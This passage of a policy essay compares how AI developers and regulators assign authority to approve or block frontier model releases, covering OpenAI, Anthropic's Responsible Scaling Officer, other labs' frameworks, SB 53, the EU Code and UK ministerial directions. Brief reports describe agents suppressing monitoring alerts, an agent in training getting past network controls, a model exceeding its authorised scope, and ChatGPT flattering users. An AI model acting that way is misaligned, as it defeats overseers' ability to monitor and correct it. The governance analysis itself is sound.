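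OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported in November. The cutoff is part of the system that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each research team to shut down its own work. In this respect it is more like a rocket range's holdfire switch than a voice link to the launch team.

These measures give the power to stop to people who can act in minutes, which a part-time board committee can't do, but they depend on alerts reaching those people. The Associated Press wrote that Bonta noted in the complaint that in October OpenAI reported finding internally deployed agents that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, so a team under pressure to save money will have a reason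 to ask for exemptions.

### Astra goes ahead and its successor waits

While OpenAI was investigating the attack, it was preparing to release a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, which roughly means the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the version in force specified none. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

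OpenAI paused some of the work because of both Astra and the Hugging Face attack, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was holding back its largest planned training run. Help Net Security reported that many Astra workloads remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, but that some already met the new standards.

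The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described the safeguards that such models would need. The company began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later, AFP reported.

Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised these safeguards when it needed them instead of taking them from an existing standard. OpenAI can reply that it specified safeguards, as the framework required, and the wording supports this because it doesn't say where the company must specify them. But the point of writing criteria in advance is to do it before anyone knows which product they will delay. OpenAI wrote the standard for Critical models in less than four weeks, while a finished product waited on the result, so whoever wrote it had far more power than a vote on the release would have given them.

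It is unclear who approved Astra's release. Under Appendix B, the decision belonged to Altman or his delegate after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, and the California agreement should have given the committee a say. An outsider can't tell whether the committee voted for the release, raised no objection or asked for changes first. If someone uses Astra to cause a disaster, investigators will have to establish these facts before they can work out who is responsible. OpenAI could easily publish a sentence naming the person who accepted the remaining risk, as Michael Griffin did for Discovery.

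By contrast, OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving the public release planned for October because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. It is unknown whether Altman made the decision on his advisers' recommendation, the committee used its power to halt the release, or the product team withdrew the model before anyone had to block it.

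The shelving is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned release over a safety test, but it doesn't help show which design works, because a chief executive with complete discretion might have done the same. A week earlier, an agent in training had got past OpenAI's network controls, and the company had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been hard to defend that month, whoever had the final say.

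### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI has since moved its reviews earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Reuters report, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, each document would be a *safety case*, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on a framework for it. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, whereas Robert Lund at Thiokol felt he had to prove that the boosters would fail.

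OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, is the most recent account of the whole process. A model starts in research sandboxes, then moves to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and then to release outside the company. It needs a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model to behave well. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls built into the products.

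The extra reviews fix part of what went wrong in July, when a release review would have come too late. They also create more decisions, and OpenAI is vague about who makes them. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Under the 2025 framework, by contrast, the group reviews every covered deployment. "May" could be loose drafting, but if OpenAI means it literally, the teams running the models will choose which decisions their reviewers see, as Microsoft did when it tested Bing in India.

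## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a voluntary set of rules on catastrophic risk called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under this policy, the chief executive and the *Responsible Scaling Officer* decide together whether a potentially dangerous model may go ahead. On paper, the officer has more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. But the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and Anthropic has given the post to its own founders.

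The first version of the policy, in September 2023, committed Anthropic to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 2.0 expanded the officer's duties in October 2024. That month Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish. Both men co-founded the company in 2021.

### Two approvals under version 2.2

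Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 14 May 2025, set *capability thresholds*, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. A model that reached this threshold needed stricter safeguards, called the ASL-3 standard.

When a model was notably more capable than the last fully tested one, staff had to test it thoroughly and argue in a Capability Report that it was still far enough below each threshold. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the officer received the report, made "the ultimate determination" and decided any questions about deployment. If the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, they also used a second report to decide whether those safeguards were good enough.

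If they chose to proceed, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust is a body of outsiders who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect directors to its board. This procedure gave the board and the Trust a chance to object before the launch, but not a vote.

The officer also had two powers that didn't depend on Amodei. They could order full testing, which might take about a month, of a model that the policy would otherwise have exempted. If a model was just below a threshold, they could limit further training until the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

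### If the two disagree

Version 2.2 of the policy had no rule for cases where the chief executive wanted to launch and the officer didn't. It most naturally reads as requiring joint sign-off, because it required a determination by both people and listed "approving" training and deployment decisions among the officer's duties.

The policy's default supports that reading. Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it, and had to restrict deployment unless it could show that the safeguards were good enough. In the Monday example, an officer who thought the missing misuse test left a gap in the argument could decline to approve the report, and the launch should then have waited.

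A chief executive could read the same words differently. Two people can make a decision together even when one of them is in charge, and the policy didn't expressly allow either to block the other. Under a footnote, Anthropic would follow "the Responsible Scaling Officer or CEO's judgment" where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, but that doesn't settle which of them prevails if they disagree.

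Even on the stronger reading, the officer didn't have a binding veto, because Anthropic's policy is voluntary and its board can change it. By contrast, federal regulations bar a US airline captain from leaving without the dispatcher's agreement. Anthropic's board could presumably also settle a dispute over the officer's refusal, in which case the refusal would only delay the launch until the board decided.

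### From launch reviews to Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.0, it replaced the reports on individual models with a *Risk Report* on its models as a group. It publishes this report every three to six months. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the chief executive and the officer to approve the report. They decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and settle "any downstream deployment or development plans". Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps this procedure and still has no rule for what happens if the two disagree.

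The officer still has a formal say, but it is less clear when they can use it. Risk Reports don't accompany each release, so Anthropic can launch a model between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its risks, but the approval procedure mentions only Risk Reports. That leaves the officer's duty to approve "relevant" development or deployment decisions, and the policy doesn't define "relevant".

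| Matter | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the chief executive and officer approve | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, and the plans that follow from it |
| Main test | Thresholds and required safeguards | Whether the benefits justify the risks |
| What the board and Trust receive | The decision and evidence, before Anthropic proceeds | The decision and evidence, promptly after approval |
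| What the board and Trust must both approve | Nothing in this procedure | A Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals |
| What the officer can do alone | Order full testing; limit further training near a threshold | Interpret the policy; trigger an outside review in some cases |

Under version 2.2, a new model stayed unreleased unless both the chief executive and the officer approved it. A Risk Report, by contrast, covers models that customers are already using. If the two can't agree on the report, the policy doesn't require Anthropic to withdraw those models, so they would probably stay in use.

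The officer has gained some freedom to interpret the policy, because the governance section of version 3.4 gives them "judgment calls on policy interpretation" and no longer mentions the chief executive's judgement as an alternative. An officer could use this to insist that the Monday launch was a relevant decision. But they would have less to cite in support of a refusal, because they could no longer point to a missing safeguard that the policy required, as they could under version 2.2. They would have to argue that the benefits don't justify the risks, which a product head with customers waiting can always dispute.

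The officer also influences the criteria, because the officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the Trust. For example, version 2.2's only amendment removed employees with extensive access to the company's systems from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the relevant threats didn't warrant protection against such employees. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard. The amendment may have been sensible, but the people who had to certify that the model met the standard had also proposed the change to it.

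### Why Anthropic loosened its commitments

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It now commits to delay in narrower circumstances, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy added a reminder that the company may also pause whenever it thinks this is wise.

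Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also came to think that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid.

The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, though he gave the company credit for announcing the change in advance. In a second post, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", but counted the "veto points" for the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust among the few parts that seemed to matter.

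Anthropic's argument about competitors is a somewhat convincing reason not to promise to stop regardless of what rivals do, but it doesn't explain why the policy has no rule for disagreements. Such a rule would only establish whether the officer's signature is necessary. It wouldn't commit Anthropic to any level of safety or give a rival an advantage.

Kaplan himself defended the rewrite, telling Time magazine that it hadn't made sense to make unilateral commitments with competitors "blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). He may be right about the competition, but he was arguing that Anthropic should give up its written commitment to pause, which was the strongest support an officer had for refusing a launch.

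### When the board and the Trust have a vote

Version 3 gave the board and the Trust less notice of ordinary decisions but gave them a vote on one kind. Anthropic may argue, in what the policy calls a *marginal risk analysis*, that its model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. If this argument plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

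Suppose a report concludes that a new Claude model could help terrorists make a biological weapon, but that a rival's model already offers nearly as much help. Amodei and the officer would then need the Trust's approval for the report, which the Trust could refuse. If the report concludes that Anthropic's safeguards keep the danger low, the two executives can approve it on their own and tell the Trust afterwards.

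It makes sense to require more approvals in this case, since almost any launch looks harmless beside a sufficiently reckless competitor. But the policy doesn't say who judges whether the argument played a major role. If the executives do, they have a reason to describe the danger as low in absolute terms and avoid the vote. Their colleagues might notice, because Anthropic must share the full report with at least 200 employees. Until version 3.4, it had promised the full report to all staff with regular security clearance.

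Version 3.2, in April 2026, let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report, gave it the power to approve the company's choice of reviewers, and required regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). These changes make the Trust less dependent on what Amodei and the officer choose to tell it. But they don't give it the power to stop a launch, which OpenAI's safety committee has.

An outside review may also arrive late. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The company hopes to complete these reviews earlier in future. Anthropic requires a full outside review only for models that could largely automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and only if the public report leaves out important information. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that it does, so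 an officer who loses an argument inside the company could still bring in outside reviewers.

The Trust's greatest power is to elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Replacing directors is too slow to stop a launch that is days away, though the possibility might still make them take the Trust's objections seriously.

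In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi read the company's share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, but the policy's approval procedure gives the committee no role of its own.

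### A founder as risk officer

Neither version 2.2 nor version 3.4 specifies who appoints the officer, who can remove them or how long they serve. Version 3.4 describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff". Under the Basel principles, by contrast, a bank's board or its risk committee should approve the dismissal of a chief risk officer. The policy doesn't name the current officer, but Zvi's reference to a veto point for the chief science officer suggests that Kaplan still held the post in early 2026.

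A chief science officer only partly fits the definition of a risk officer, because he presumably helps direct the research whose results he has to judge. He also gains if the company does well. Kaplan held about 242 million Class A shares on 30 September 2026, McCandlish about 243 million and Amodei about 245 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic expects a valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which a 1% stake would be worth $15 billion.

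The two people who approve a Risk Report at Anthropic would make or lose almost the same amount on the company's shares. The risk managers in Berg's mortgage study earned a fixed salary, so they did not have this conflict.

Founders who have worked together for years may also make the same mistakes, because they probably share many beliefs about which dangers are real and how much a delay would help a competitor. A second founder is therefore likely to catch fewer of Amodei's mistakes than an equally able outsider would.

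The best argument for appointing a founder is that a billionaire co-founder, unlike the risk staff at HBOS, needs neither a promotion nor a salary, so he is free to say no. He also has some power over the company that doesn't depend on its chief executive. The seven founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each has one vote on how to use it, so Kaplan's vote counts as much as Amodei's.

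A founder is therefore well protected if he refuses a launch, but he has more reasons than most people to approve one. An officer hired from outside, on a fixed salary and with no shares, would have fewer reasons to approve a launch but less protection if they refused one, unless the rules made dismissal difficult. Anthropic could reduce both problems by appointing such an officer and requiring the Trust's consent to remove them.

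### Reporting a breach by the officer

Anthropic's staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the officer is one of the people who receive and handle these reports. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised a way to pass reports about the officer's conduct to a board member. Under version 3.4, at least one recipient of such a report must be on the board. Staff can also choose to send other reports to an executive who doesn't work under the officer. Anthropic promises to protect people who report breaches from retaliation. In early 2026, it added a way to ask informally about possible breaches.

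There is no matching guarantee for a report about the chief executive. Suppose Amodei launched a model without the officer's approval. An employee could tell the officer, who would already know, or another executive, whose boss might well be Amodei. The board would still learn of the report eventually, because it receives quarterly updates on all reports, confirmed or not. It should hear promptly if an investigation confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk. But by then customers might have used the model for weeks.

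In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had breached its scaling policy by finishing one set of tests three days late and omitting some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The change may have improved the tests, but it also made the deadline easier to meet.

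An outside firm is supposed to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its procedures. The firm doesn't assess whether the decisions were right, so it could establish that the officer approved a report but not that the officer should have refused.

### Launches that Anthropic delayed

There seems to be no public record of a Responsible Scaling Officer blocking a launch that the chief executive wanted. It is unclear what part the officer played in the known delays.

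In February 2025, senior safety staff worried that without the right safeguards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people make biological weapons. Days before the model's release, Amodei learned of their concern in a Slack message, Bloomberg Businessweek reported. Anthropic released the model on 24 February, so any delay was short. But the episode shows that a late warning could reach the chief executive, whereas Thiokol's objection to launching Challenger never reached NASA's top officials.

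Amodei has also listed his company's delay of a later model, Mythos, among the decisions he cites as evidence that it accepts real costs for safety. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had criticised the company for giving up its unilateral commitments to slow down. Zvi agreed that the decisions Amodei listed had been expensive, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

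A much larger delay began in November 2026, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei announced the pause in an essay on 30 November. Weeks earlier, Zvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did.

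In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's actions as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". He also reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could give the Trust and the board facts that don't pass through Amodei or the officer.

The pause is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, and it weakens the criticism that the new policy would never interfere with business. But a chief executive can hold back products under any of the designs in use, including one in which the risk officer has no power. The officer's approval would matter if Amodei decided to resume releases and the officer thought it was too soon.

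## Other AI developers, and what law and codes require

OpenAI lets its chief executive reject safety advice, and Anthropic requires a second approval but has no rule for a disagreement. Five other large developers disclose less about who decides. Their rules are in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and a framework from xAI (2026). None describes a risk officer who can stop a release that top executives want, and none contains an override clause.

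| Developer and date | Who recommends | Who decides on release | Can a risk officer block it? | Override clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Not stated | "The appropriate governance function" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta, April 2026 | Teams and reviewers assess the remaining risk | Chief AI Officer | Apparently not | Not stated |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Not stated | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Yes, if these executives count as risk officers | Not stated |
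| Amazon, February 2025 | Testers report their results | Senior leadership | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI, June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

"Not stated" doesn't mean that a power doesn't exist. A company may have internal rules that it hasn't published.

### Who approves a release

Microsoft comes closest to giving the decision to a risk officer. Whoever recommends a release must argue that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy it securely. The executives responsible for the AI governance programme, or their delegates, then approve or refuse the release. They must also judge whether staff made an honest attempt to find out what the model can do.

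If those executives don't also run products, their refusal is close to a veto by the second line. But Microsoft hasn't published a rule on whether the chief executive could overturn it. The company also promises to pause work on a model if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, but doesn't specify who makes that finding.

Microsoft's framework mainly covers models that the company develops. It also covers another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The framework therefore probably would not have covered the early GPT-4 that Microsoft tested on Bing users in India in 2022, although the company's broader AI rules would apply to such a test now.

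At Amazon, testers must tell senior leadership when a model exceeds one of three danger thresholds. Their report goes to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president of the team that built the model. Senior leaders approve the safeguards. When deciding whether to launch the model, they also review a second report on how well those safeguards work.

The chief security officer is the nearest equivalent to a risk officer in this process, but the framework gives that person only a copy of the report. The testers also have to report only when a test result is above a threshold. In the Monday example, nobody had run the misuse test, so the testers would not have had to report anything.

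xAI promises to release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but doesn't identify who determines this. Its governance section is a few lines long. The framework mentions "risk owners" only in connection with incidents, where they are responsible for reducing known risks and watching for emergencies. xAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year. When it releases an updated model, it "may" run a smaller evaluation, so someone has to decide whether a new release needs one.

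### Google's unnamed decision-maker

When one of Google DeepMind's models reaches a danger threshold, the company normally releases it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. For the more serious thresholds, staff must also write a safety case. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases".

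How much power a forum's members have depends on how it makes decisions, which its name doesn't reveal. If the forum needs everyone's agreement, each member can veto the release, at least until someone escalates the dispute. If the chair decides after hearing the others, the other members can only advise. Google DeepMind mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures", but doesn't say where an escalated objection goes.

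Google DeepMind can also treat a release as adding little risk if another company already offers a similarly capable model with weak safeguards. At Anthropic, a decision that relies heavily on this argument needs the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind's framework sets no higher level of approval for such decisions.

In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbyists. Some people inside Google worried that the move would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

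The three lines model partly supports moving reviewers away from the people who build the product. But global affairs has its own reason to want reassuring findings, because its job includes presenting the company to governments. How much the move matters also depends on whether the team votes on releases or only supplies evidence to those who do.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google released Gemini 4 Argon in September only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Koray Kavukçuoğlu, the company's chief AI architect, wrote that a model at this level needed "a phased approach". As with OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, it isn't clear whether a reviewer insisted on the restriction or the executives chose it themselves.

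### A risk director who works under the decision-maker

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), decision-making authority in Meta's earlier framework "remains unclear". The second version, which Meta announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the decision-makers.

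The Chief AI Officer and the director have to act together at one stage, when they assign the model a risk threshold before staff add any safeguards. The threshold determines the protections the model needs before Meta can consider a release. If the director thinks the risk is critical and the Chief AI Officer thinks it is only high, the framework doesn't settle whose view prevails. The director could presumably withhold agreement, which is probably the director's strongest power.

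At the release stage, the Chief AI Officer *or* the director may ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. On its own, this rule would create what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, where one approval is enough. But the accountability section requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. Together, the two passages imply that the director can't release a model alone, and that the Chief AI Officer can probably release one that the director opposes.

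The Chief AI Officer also supervises the director and is responsible for giving the director enough staff, money and computing power. Alexandr Wang held the post when Meta published the framework. He also led the lab that built the company's new model, Muse Spark, so the director reported to someone with a strong interest in the launch. Claudia Russ Anderson was in a similar position at Wells Fargo, where she reported to the head of the division whose sales practices she had to monitor.

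Meta plans to let staff report breaches of the framework confidentially or anonymously. Every report will go to the internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the director, and the framework makes no exception for reports about the Chief AI Officer. The framework makes Meta's board responsible for overseeing product and regulatory compliance, but it doesn't give the director a right to take an objection to the board.

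### The allegations about Meta's chatbots and minors

Court filings that Reuters reported in January 2026 describe an earlier disagreement at Meta. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued the company over child safety on its platforms and obtained internal messages, many from early 2024. He alleged that Meta, led by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected its safety staff's recommendations and failed to stop chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors.

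According to the filings, child-safety staff objected to romantic chatbots that portrayed people under 18. An employee also wrote that staff had pushed to let parents turn the chatbots off, and that managers in charge of generative AI had resisted, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

Meta denied the state's account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of picking out documents to create a misleading picture. He said the messages showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 characters for romance.

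The message about parental controls is second-hand evidence of what Zuckerberg decided, and the state chose which messages to put in its filing. If the state's account is right, though, the safety staff could only advise. They raised the problem before much of the alleged harm occurred, but executives could proceed without answering them in writing.

Meta's new framework wouldn't have changed this. It covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so a dispute over chatbots and teenagers falls under the company's general launch review. OpenAI's framework has a similar gap, since it didn't cover the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

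### California and New York ask for disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened experts to propose a new approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out these processes. The law doesn't require a risk officer, let alone one who is independent or can block a release.

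The law requires large developers to give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Reports shared only once a quarter would usually arrive too late to stop a particular launch. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive the report about them, a safeguard that Meta's planned procedure doesn't mention.

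The duty to comply could still make a voluntary veto stronger. If a company's published framework requires the risk officer's approval for every release, a chief executive who launches without it puts the company in violation of its framework, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, the publicity would probably matter more than the penalty.

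The same duty gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that describes its governance vaguely has little to breach. SB 53 requires companies to describe practices that "ensure implementation" of their processes, and Google DeepMind and xAI both have governance sections that closely follow this language without naming a decision-maker. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called Google DeepMind's new governance section "thin". Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly found that companies across the industry had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked independent audits and clear decision authority.

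New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. This would have made specific people answerable for failures without giving them power over a release. Later amendments brought the Act much closer to California's law, which emphasizes a published framework.

### The EU's independent risk executive

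The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories must base their go/no-go decisions on whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) sets out. They must also define who is responsible for those risks at every level of the company. The Code divides the work into four parts and describes an arrangement that will be presumed to satisfy this requirement:

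- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks belongs to executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** means checking that the whole system works and reporting the result to the board or an independent body. Someone such as a head of internal audit is responsible for it.

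This is the three lines model with a board committee above it. Of the rules considered here, the Code comes closest to requiring an independent risk officer. Signatories also commit to giving the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to letting staff challenge decisions about risk. But the Code doesn't give the risk executive the power to block a release. The heads of research and product still own the risk, and a signatory may choose a different arrangement if it can show that the alternative also works.

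Some existing posts would not fit the arrangement well. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk works under an executive responsible for building models. Anthropic couldn't easily present its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is apparently its chief science officer, as the independent executive, though it could argue that it meets the Code in another way.

The research organisation METR wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template to help companies draft their own frameworks. The template draws on both the Code and SB 53, and METR stresses that it isn't a recommendation. Its summary lists the four responsibilities and allows development or release only when the risk "is deemed acceptable". A company could copy that wording without deciding who judges whether the risk is acceptable.

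### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI risk. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord can't be enforced in court, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

A risk officer could take an objection to a board committee, but only if the officer has a right to approach it and the directors can meet before the launch. An external auditor is more independent of the product team than an employee can be, but auditors usually check whether a company follows its own procedures. An auditor could find that a company had properly followed its procedure even if that procedure let the chief executive overrule every objection.

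### Do researchers favour a veto?

Most published proposals for AI companies recommend strengthening the risk function, which is currently weak, rather than giving it a binding veto. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored AI developers' published frameworks on risk management, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. It also found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and that it isn't clear who makes the final decision or has a right of veto.

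These scores measure what companies have published, so a developer that has an effective risk officer but hasn't published anything about the role would still get 0%. The study also predates Meta's new framework. The study's finding about vague language matters more for outsiders, who can't hold a company to a rule they haven't seen.

Schuett, who proposed applying the three lines model to AI companies, makes a separate case for the third line, internal audit, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Internal auditors could find weaknesses in how the company manages risk, give directors a more accurate picture and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Schuett accepts that audits slow companies down and that senior managers can capture the auditors.

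An audit wouldn't replace a veto, because audits usually happen after the launch. An auditor might discover in March that product heads had launched six models without finishing the misuse tests, and the board could then change the rules. But the auditor wouldn't normally be involved when the risk officer asked for two more weeks before Monday's launch. Finding the pattern afterwards may be enough if launches are frequent and each does limited harm. It is much less useful if the first bad launch could be a catastrophe.

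The French non-profit SaferAI, which rates developers' risk management, proposes a similar division of work in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Named risk owners manage particular risks, and the company sets out in advance how it will make go/no-go decisions. Risk staff advise and challenge management, while auditors and the board check the system. This favours giving the risk officer only a right to escalate, backed by criteria that are harder to dispute just before a launch because they were written in advance.

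The main exception is the Future of Life Institute, which wants OpenAI to "remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group". Its recommendations for Google DeepMind are more conventional: an executive risk officer, clear decision-making authority and an independent audit.

Removing the override would bring the group's advice much closer to a veto, but only if OpenAI also gave the group's members secure terms of appointment and required releases to wait for the group's answer. The group would need a deadline so that it couldn't block a launch by never reaching a decision.

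## Override clauses and written directions

A company that lets its chief executive overrule the risk officer still has to decide how hard that should be. The British government has long had a rule that makes overrides easy but hard to hide. A minister can order a department to spend money on something its most senior official thinks fails the spending rules. The order, called a *ministerial direction*, must be in writing, and the official sends copies to Parliament and its auditor.

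The official who objects is the department's *accounting officer*, normally the permanent secretary, who heads the department and answers personally to Parliament for its spending. Accounting officers only partly fit the definition of a risk officer, because they also have to carry out the policies they assess.

### From objection to direction

HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* sets four tests. Spending must be *regular* (lawful and properly authorised), *proper* (in keeping with high standards of public conduct), good *value for money* compared with the alternatives or with doing nothing, and *feasible* on the planned timetable. If a proposal fails any of them, the procedure is as follows:

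1. The accounting officer tells the minister about the conflict and considers whether a change to the policy would solve it.
2. If it wouldn't, and the minister wants to go ahead anyway, the accounting officer asks for a written direction and specifies which test the proposal fails. A spoken direction needs prompt confirmation in writing.
3. Once the minister gives the direction, the accounting officer must follow it "without further ado".
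4. The accounting officer promptly copies the papers to two parliamentary committees, the Treasury, and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office.
5. The accounting officer also has both letters published online, unless the public interest requires secrecy. Even then, the committees and the auditor get the papers, with an estimate of when publication will be possible.

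The accounting officer has a duty to ask for a direction, not just a right. At NASA in 1986, by contrast, Stanley Reinartz could choose not to pass Thiokol's objection any higher. An accounting officer who doesn't ask for a direction on a bad proposal has to defend it as their own, and the Treasury's "acid test" is whether they could do so. The duty also makes the request less of a personal affront to the minister, who knows that the rules require it.

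A direction doesn't make unlawful spending lawful, and it doesn't replace the Treasury's consent, which departments need for anything novel or contentious. A minister can therefore overrule their own accounting officer but not the Treasury. After a direction, the accounting officer should still try to bring the policy back within the rules and, if circumstances change significantly, ask whether the minister still supports it. The Treasury updated the guidance in April 2026, but the changes listed by govukdiff (2026), a site that tracks edits to government pages, concern other parts of it.

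### How often ministers use them

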